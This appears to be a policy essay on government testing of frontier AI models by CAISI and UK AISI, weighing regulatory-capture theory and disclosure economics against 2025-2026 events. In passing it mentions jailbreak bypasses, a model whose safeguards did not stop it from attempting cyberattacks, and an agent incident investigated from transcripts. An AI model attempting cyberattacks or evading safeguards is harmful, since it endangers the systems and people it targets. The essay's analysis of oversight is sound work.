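Nolan reports that smaller labs and those with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fear losing customers to "government-approved" closed models. The August framework appears to exclude open-weight models, so their makers may be unable to get a government test even if they want one. These labs have an interest in complaining, and their fears do not show that buyers behave this way. Sales figures or a survey of corporate customers would be much better evidence.

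### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has given American labs useful publicity by testing their Chinese competitors. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure, according to GovConExec. Lutnick promoted the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration had ordered the comparison, so the labs may not have suggested it.

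The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 came within seven percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and on one maths test the two tied. The large gaps were in the other three:

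| Benchmark | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |

The ranking is probably fair, although CAISI developed the first two benchmarks itself. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so developers have less chance to train their models on them. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

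Some of the report's results favored V4 over American models. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine capability tests.

Other reports cover more than security. In its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also measured political censorship and counted downloads. A month after release, the model had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same point. Download figures can show officials how far a risky model has spread, but they would also interest a competitor's sales team.

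In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a newer Moonshot model with the best American ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. They could hardly have done this without the labs' help, so access contributed directly to a comparison that flattered the American labs. But the public versions have those safeguards switched on, so ordinary customers would not get the performance reported.

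CAISI's reports on Chinese models probably help American labs commercially. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI's research on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Some of the warnings are useful, such as the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the commercial benefit is a poor reason for a lab to cooperate, because a company that avoids DeepSeek may buy from any American lab, including one that has never let CAISI test its models.

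### One office to call, and a hand in the rules

When Lutnick made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing in 2025, he offered labs a practical advantage. A lab that deals with one office can explain a new model once, negotiate one set of secrecy terms and get one list of concerns, instead of several lists that may conflict.

By summer 2026 labs were dealing with many government offices again. Anthropic's account of the ten weeks to 30 June lists the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. Nolan reports that a mix of officials will run reviews under the August framework. OpenAI would rather have CAISI in charge than the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In July Lehane called for "a consistent and repeatable approach".

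Labs have had more success in getting a say in the rules. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, though an official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Only companies that take part get details of the final version, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor points out that a company outside the briefings may have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

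A lab could gain by helping to write a standard. Anthropic, for example, is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. The bypass that led to the June export controls would score low on this criterion, because weaker models could match it in Anthropic's tests. If officials had been using the scale in June, they would have had less reason to impose the controls.

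Khan accepts that labs must contribute to the methods because they employ most of the experts. But she wants the public body to have the final say, since whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Influence over the methods could be worth more to a lab than any single test result, because it affects every later test of its own and its competitors' models.

### When the government can punish a refusal

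The US government buys AI, controls its export and sometimes faces AI companies in court. A lab has to consider all of this when officials ask for nominally voluntary access to its models, even if nobody mentions it.

The best documented exchange ended the export controls. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the department had lifted them after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

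On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models. The reported terms of the letter do not include testing before release, and Anthropic presents its promise partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government. The link between the letter and the promise is therefore an inference, but a strong one. If Anthropic later withdrew the access, it would almost certainly wonder whether the controls would come back.

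The controls might not have survived in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic's new models were offline in the meantime. Bove adds that the company was preparing to list its shares, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. Officials can therefore put a lot of pressure on a lab even when their legal powers are doubtful.

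OpenAI faced milder pressure in late June, when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed less than two weeks after Anthropic had taken its models down, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal.

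OpenAI planned its full launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days after customers had started using it. Two cases can't establish that the more cooperative lab got better treatment, and Anthropic had been working with many of the same officials for weeks before the controls. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, Anthropic got into trouble for refusing to pull a product, even though it had been willing to have its models tested.

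The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence of pressure to accept testing, because it concerned how the military could use Claude. Bove connects the two, describing Anthropic's June promises as a reset of its relationship with the government, but the reset did not settle the dispute. A judge ruled in August that the supply-chain designation was unlawful. In October the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's AI after an appeals court allowed it to exclude Claude from its systems and contract work, MeriTalk (2026) reports.

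Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the American system a "de facto licensing regime" in a comment quoted by Nolan. That fairly describes Anthropic's position after Lutnick's letter, but goes too far for labs that officials have not threatened. Britain has much less power over American labs. Nobody has reported any penalty for Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1, but the company appears to have complied when the White House asked it to keep new models from the institute.

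## Does the exchange make testers serve the labs?

Officials can pressure a lab, but a lab can also pressure its tester by withholding the next model. Critics fear this leads to regulatory capture. Researchers have studied capture for decades in railways, banking, medicines and pollution control. They disagree about how it works, and some think people allege it far too readily.

### What an industry wants from the state

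In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

Stigler argued that an industry with enough political influence will want officials to use the state's power to coerce for its benefit, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. He thought keeping out competitors was usually worth more than cash, because new firms would arrive to share a subsidy. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board was created in 1938.

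He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. If economic interests shaped the rules, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks threatened railways less) and where the roads were good. They did, and these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

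However, a pattern in who benefits does not show how they came to benefit. Good roads, for example, can carry heavier trucks regardless of what the railways want. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's most notable weakness.

CAISI and UK AISI have hardly any of the powers on Stigler's list. They cannot keep a competitor out of the market or fix a price. The closest match is help against substitutes. Stigler's example was butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. CAISI's unflattering reports on Chinese models may help American labs against those competitors, though nobody has shown that a lab asked for them.

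### How an agency can hide what it knows

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) explains capture in terms of who has information. Its model has a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the firm's terms. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and at the start only the firm knows which. Congress lacks the time and expertise to find out, so it relies on the agency.

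The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can then show Congress the proof or pretend that the search failed. If the agency finds nothing, it has to say so, because it cannot forge proof.

If Congress learns that the firm is efficient, it pays only what an efficient firm needs. If the agency reports that it found nothing, Congress has to offer terms that an inefficient firm could also accept, and an efficient firm keeps the difference as extra profit. An efficient firm will therefore reward the agency for silence, while an inefficient firm offers nothing because it gains nothing from silence.

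Congress can respond by paying the agency a bonus for proof that is at least as large as the value to officials of any favours the firm would offer them to hide it. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and the firm has to spend $2 to give officials a benefit they value at $1, because secret favours are clumsy and risky. The firm can then offer officials at most $5 million worth of benefit, so a $5 million bonus is enough to keep them from hiding the proof. In general, the bonus has to be at least the value of silence to the firm divided by what the firm spends to deliver a dollar of benefit. Congress can also change the firm's terms so that silence is worth less to it. Laffont and Tirole show that Congress should do some of this even though it weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

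A regulated firm usually influences its regulator by means other than bribes. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, silence about the agency's failings, and pressure through elected politicians. A lab can also offer the chance to test its next model, which the monopolist they describe could not.

Laffont and Tirole's model fits AI testing well in one respect. A working jailbreak is proof, since anyone with access can try it, while a failure to find one is ambiguous. The safeguards may be strong, or the tester may have run out of time or stopped trying. But the model assumes that an agency's budget fixes its chance of finding proof, so it leaves out the possibility that the agency searches less hard. For AI testers, this is probably a bigger danger than hiding a finding, because an official who never looks has no finding that a whistleblower could leak.

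They also found that pressures from opposed groups need not cancel out. In one version of the model, environmentalists want less output and the firm wants more profit, but both gain when Congress stays ignorant. A tester could face similar pressure from two sides if a lab wants a weakness kept quiet for commercial reasons and security officials want it kept quiet so that an enemy can't use it.

### The price of a harsh report

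Suppose a tester expects to examine ten more of a lab's models, but there is a 30% chance that the lab will permanently end the tester's access if it publishes a harsh report on the current one. Publishing the report would then reduce the number of future models the tester can expect to examine by three (0.3 × 10).

The tester might decide that the report is worth losing three tests if the finding would stop a dangerous release. But if the lab has already heard about the flaw in private and promised to fix it, publication may seem to achieve little. A public-spirited official could then soften the wording to protect the next ten tests, without anyone having taken a favour or told a lie.

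But the same reasoning applies to the next model. Labs keep releasing models, so there are always about ten more to come, and the tester never reaches the last one, when it could speak freely without risking future access. A tester that speaks freely every time won't keep access for long. If each harsh report carries a 30% risk of losing access, the chance of still having it after three reports is about 34%.

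These figures depend on how the lab behaves. If an angry lab stayed away for only two models, the tester's expected loss from a harsh report would be 0.6 of a test. If the lab badly needed the tester, the risk of it staying away might be 5%, and the expected loss would fall to half a test. So giving the lab something valuable can make a tester more independent, because the lab also loses something by walking away. Anthropic could not easily replace the nuclear weapons experts who helped build its classifier, but a team that does ordinary red-teaming is easier to replace and so has more reason to worry about giving offence.

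### Officials who come to agree with the industry

The officials in these theories respond to rewards. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, focuses more on officials who sincerely believe they are serving the public. He describes a process he calls cultural capture, in which these officials tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of high status, and people in their social circle.

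Some of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers sort people into groups on trivial grounds, the members give more money to their own group. In another experiment, researchers gave some participants "star" status, supposedly based on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

Kwak thinks similar instincts helped banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials and lobbyists were often the same sort of people at different stages of their careers. He also describes a visit by staff from the new consumer protection bureau to a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but turned out to work for the bank's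 regulator.

Government testers have plenty of opportunity to pick up the labs' way of thinking. They have at times been in weekly or even daily contact with lab staff, and they read the same research and use the same jargon. Contact may soon get closer for some evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which warns of capture by industry and by ideology, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. A government tester embedded in a lab could easily start to think like its staff.

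Several people have also moved between the labs and the government institutes that test their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic.

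It is hard to say how such moves affect the testing. A researcher who comes from a lab may sympathise with former colleagues but also know where they cut corners. An official who hopes to join a lab has a reason to be agreeable. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers who were too firm with contractors might hurt their chances of a second career. For a red-teamer, though, breaking a lab's safeguards impressively may be the best way to get hired. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, add that closing the revolving door would waste useful experience.

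Culture can also pull officials away from an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already care about the environment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI pays less than the private sector. Many of its recruits presumably accept lower pay because they worry about AI. They may be as hard to win over as the environmental officials. Their common ground with a lab's safety team might even be suspicion of the lab's management.

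Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that he can't prove cultural capture in most cases, because regulatory decisions always have many causes and data on officials' social lives are hard to find.

### When pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best experimental evidence on testers who depend on the companies they test comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The law there requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

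The trial lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in each region for a reformed system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
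- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. When the researchers sent the independent agency to check, they found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

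Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from the reformed plants getting better auditors. The reformed plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

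The old system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. But the auditors' need to please the client outweighed these safeguards.

The trial can't show which of the four features mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

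An AI lab doesn't pay CAISI or UK AISI for a favourable report, so its testers don't face the most direct pressure that auditors faced in Gujarat. But a lab has more power than an Indian dye factory because it can decline to be tested at all. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, so it had to hire an auditor. An AI tester's work is also much harder to check. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it. Repeating a test of an unreleased model requires the lab's permission, and two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous the model is.

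### Drug reviews that ended just before the deadline

Research on American drug approvals bears on a different worry, that testers have to finish by a fixed date. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. Critics said this made the agency too dependent on the companies' money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). A 1997 revision shortened the target for standard reviews to ten months and kept the target for priority drugs at six months.

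The FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications on time. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, studied the deadlines' effects with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. They collected approval times for every new type of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and looked at how the timing changed once the deadlines existed. They also found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to run into safety problems later.

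The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter said that his conclusions still held and that the FDA's records also contained errors.

Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. The drugs were also not assigned to deadlines at random. Reviewers may finish the easy applications early and use all the available time on the doubtful ones. If so, the drugs approved just before the deadline would have been riskier under any timetable.

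The study suggests that a time limit can weaken scrutiny even where officials are honest and have the power to say no. Even if the deadlines did cause harm, that wouldn't prove that the fees had captured the FDA, because a reviewer paid by taxpayers would also make mistakes in a rush.

AI testers often work under deadlines too, as the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 and UK AISI's unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra show. But they are under less pressure than the FDA to reach a verdict, because they don't have to approve anything on the last day. They can report that a test is unfinished, as UK AISI did, though this protects the public only if the lab or someone else then acts on the unfinished testing. A lab that controls the release date can also make a test less thorough by sending the model late, without discussing the results at all.

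### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter also edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) with the historian David Moss. In it, they complain that people see capture behind almost every regulatory failure. Suspicious circumstances can justify investigating whether a regulator has been captured, but they don't prove that it has.

In their definition, industry captures regulation when it turns the rules, or the way officials apply them, consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own. The industry has to have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore

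- say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Some famous examples of capture don't meet this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

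Their standard also rules out treating every contact with industry as suspicious. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, draws on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that regulators of a complicated industry may have to rely on the industry for specialised information. The resulting policy can favour the industry even when the regulators are pursuing the public interest, and it may still be better than the alternatives. AI is an example, since nobody outside a lab knows an unreleased model as well as the people who trained it.

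Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, an industry makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or completely replaced it. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. A tester that found real flaws but described them too gently would be weakly captured, and closing it down would leave the public worse off.

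The standard may miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept, because it requires evidence of intent, which a careful company will not leave behind. It will often miss cultural capture, as well as testers that go easy on a lab without being asked. Outsiders also lack access to most AI testing agreements and many of the reports. Failure to prove capture in AI testing is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence than it would be for an agency that holds public hearings.

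### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering debate towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine information management, and seven cultural capture through status.

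Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak AI regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised certain goals. This is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms try to weaken or remove regulation, than to the kind Stigler described, in which firms want strict rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than Stigler's kind.

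The counts show which channels the experts had in mind, but not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The interviews also covered influence over policy as a whole, which is broader than influence over a tester's findings. An agency can resist every attempt to change a report and still work within an agenda that industry helped set.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' influence is a growing threat to the rule of law. Their evidence includes former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These moves make the worry about staff moving to labs more credible in general, but they do not show that any tester at CAISI or UK AISI favoured a future employer.

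*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used a computer simulation to model an evaluator that depended on AI providers for revenue and favoured one of them, called Apex. Apex's market share rose by about eight percentage points on average, while its spending on safety and average safety across the industry both fell slightly. Apex gained mainly because it could put more entries on the leaderboard and knew more about how the evaluator weighted its scores. Any provider in that position would have gained, however safe or unsafe its models were. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that an evaluator could distort a market through unequal access without falsifying any results.

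### The record at CAISI and UK AISI

Applying the Carpenter-Moss standard requires defining what a good tester would do. A reasonable definition is that a good tester searches for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards as hard as its time and budget allow, and reports its findings to people who can act on them. Evidence could show that a tester had failed to do either.

UK AISI depends on the labs' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses access. A lab could therefore punish the institute quietly by withholding access.

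But the institute doesn't seem to have learned to keep quiet in 2026. Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1 weeks after the critical report on Mythos 5, yet before the end of September the institute published its unwelcome finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The White House was already asking OpenAI to hold back new models at the time. If Anthropic's refusal had frightened the institute, it should have been gentler with the remaining labs. It might have softened other reports without outsiders knowing, but this is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against capture by the labs.

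CAISI is harder to judge, partly because it has stopped publishing its research, but its small budget is a clear weakness. With $10 million a year, the agency can't hire many specialists at close to a lab's salaries, and it will be tempted to accept help, such as the computing power and staff that Anthropic has offered. Such help makes better tests possible, but it also gives the agency more to lose if it annoys Anthropic.

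ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may have its own reasons, since it would rather deal with CAISI than with the NSA, but a lab that wanted a weak tester would be unlikely to lobby for a larger budget for it.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since. Without stable leadership, CAISI may find it harder to back a junior tester against an angry lab. There is no public evidence that a lab caused either departure.

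| Fact | How it could help labs | Evidence that labs brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| Testing depends on goodwill | Testers may avoid giving offence | Labs do decide on access, but nobody has shown that a report was softened to keep it |
| Staff move between labs and testers | Testers may identify with labs or want jobs there | Labs hire former officials; no favour in return is known |
| CAISI has $10 million a year | Fewer and shallower tests | None; OpenAI has asked for more funding |
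| CAISI keeps losing directors | Less protection for staff who report bad news | None |
| Officials asked to report to the White House | Politicians may mute findings to please industry | None so far |

Only the first two rows describe pressures that labs can apply. These pressures could plausibly make testers serve the labs, but neither row includes evidence that they led a tester away from the public interest.

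### Control from the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the technology news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

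The following month, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise safety decisions and that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and perhaps more money.

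The critics have two fears, which require different evidence. One is that labs persuaded the White House to take over CAISI so that it would go easier on them. That would be an indirect form of capture, through the pressure on elected politicians that Laffont and Tirole mention. The other is that the White House wanted control for its own purposes. That would be political control, which can be just as bad for the public but doesn't make CAISI serve the labs.

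Earlier research shows how easily observers confuse industry influence with political influence. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the American mine safety regulator by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees affected the agency's actions beyond the mining industry's own influence. Another contributor to their book, Christopher Carrigan, studied the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 and became a standard example of regulatory capture. Oil companies did influence it, but voters and legislators also pushed it in a pro-industry direction by giving it aims that could conflict.

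CAISI has conflicting aims too. It looks for faults in American models while acting as industry's main contact in government, and it is part of a department whose job is to promote American business. Officials in that position might play down a fault because they want the country to stay ahead of China, even without pressure from any lab.

A tester captured by the industry would be lenient with labs in general, while one under political control might be lenient with the president's friends and harsh with companies that had quarrelled with him. The administration has been harsh with Anthropic, which lost access to Pentagon business and had to take two models offline. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs as a group run American AI policy, though a better-connected lab might still get favours.

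CAISI's conduct in that dispute is ambiguous. According to Anthropic, CAISI had a favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. That opinion came while the Pentagon was shunning the company, which may show that CAISI's experts reported what they found regardless of politics. But it also came just as the Commerce Department was ready to lift its controls, so it suited both Anthropic and the department.

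### Testers without a veto have less to sell

Nobody has shown that CAISI or UK AISI changed a finding to please a lab. This counts in favor of voluntary testing, because critics have had three years to find a case and former staff do talk to journalists. But secrecy would make evidence of such a change scarce, and a tester that decided not to pursue a promising attack would leave no altered document behind.

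They can also argue that neither body has enough power over labs to be worth corrupting. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so its approval can be worth billions of dollars to a company. A lab can release a model despite a harsh report from CAISI, and it can still be sued after a favorable one. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the lab has only a small stake in the tester's silence, so it has little reason to use money or goodwill to buy it.

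I find this argument stronger for private findings than for public ones.

A private warning lets the lab fix the flaw with little harm to itself. Publishing the warning can drive away customers or give officials a reason to impose controls like those of June 2026, which might matter a great deal to a company preparing to sell shares.

The stakes would also rise if governments gave test results more legal weight, for instance through a liability cap that depended on a favourable report. Laffont and Tirole advised Congress to keep such stakes low.

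Even without winning a tester's favour, a lab that fears harsh reports can benefit if the tester stays small, gets models late and never gains the power to stop a release. This is the corrosive capture that Moss and Carpenter think is now more common, and a tester's lack of power doesn't prevent it. The labs differ publicly on whether government should have that power, with OpenAI's blueprint denying CAISI a veto and Anthropic's proposal giving the government one.

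## Who decides which results are disclosed?

Even a tester that would never soften a report to please a lab can leave the public badly informed, because bad results may never be found or published. The lab decides what the tester can access, including which version of the model, for how long, and with which tools and documents. The lab and the tester then decide which findings to disclose, and the tester often needs permission to publish. In the United States, the White House now has a say in disclosure too.

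### What the lab lets the tester see

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, gives the most detailed public account of these limits. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes METR's terms with OpenAI.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. These dates left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR also did not review how OpenAI ran its investigation or what it planned to fix.

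The three investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a broader set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read all of it in the time they had, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

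If METR had stopped after the first visit, it would have based its conclusions on a narrower set of data. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more, but it could have refused, and METR could then have done little except mention that data was missing. Judging by their published terms, CAISI and UK AISI appear to be in much the same position.

A lab can also limit a test without meaning to, as OpenAI may have done in 2024 when it sent the two governments a version of o1 that was bad at using tools.

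METR now wants outside investigators to have much broader access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Running a model lets investigators change the circumstances and see whether the agent does the same thing again, which they can't learn from a transcript of what it did once.

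Congress could strengthen the government testers' position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime and the government could block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act. The July version of that bill would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would. Testers could much more easily ask for more time or a better version if their department could stop a release.

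### From a joint report to a sentence in a blog post

The American and British report on o1 is a good example of what the public can learn when testers publish their own results. NIST gives scores for o1 alongside those of the best comparison model:

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US institute | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK institute | 36% | 46% |
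| Improving machine-learning models | US institute | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK institute | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 57% | 58% |

o1 was ahead on the American cyber tests, but by only four challenges out of 40 (18 to 14, or 45% to 35%), and it was behind on the British ones. A lab could have quoted only the American result to impress customers, or only the British one to reassure a worried official. Because the two institutes published together, readers could see that neither result settled much. NIST also warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margins of error.

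The report left out UK AISI's biology findings, which the institute kept private. It noted the omission, so readers could tell that the institute had tested biology.

The lab decides what goes into its system card. OpenAI did this fairly in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which included unwelcome findings from UK AISI, but readers still have to trust that the company left out nothing important. UK AISI can reduce that reliance on trust somewhat by publishing separately, as it did later in September with its finding on Astra's simulated attacks.

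Sometimes the public sees only a lab's summary of what an evaluator thought. In 2025 OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that its safeguards had become substantially stronger, but the dozen or more vulnerability reports behind that view stayed private. In June 2026 Anthropic summed up CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards in one sentence. Both statements may be accurate, but a lab is much more likely to quote a favorable opinion than a critical one.

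### Why silence doesn't always give a lab away

A lab shouldn't be able to hide a bad result for long, according to one argument in economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how buyers can work out bad news from a seller's silence.

Suppose that labs' test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with higher scores meaning safer models, and that a lab can withhold its score but can't lie about it. If readers first assume that a silent lab has an average score of 50, every lab above 50 will publish to get credit for its score. The remaining silent labs average 25, so readers lower their estimate, and every lab above 25 publishes. The next estimate is 12.5, and the process continues until only a lab with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

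This breaks down if readers can't be sure a lab has a result. Ronald Dye made this point about company managers and their investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and it applies just as well to AI labs.

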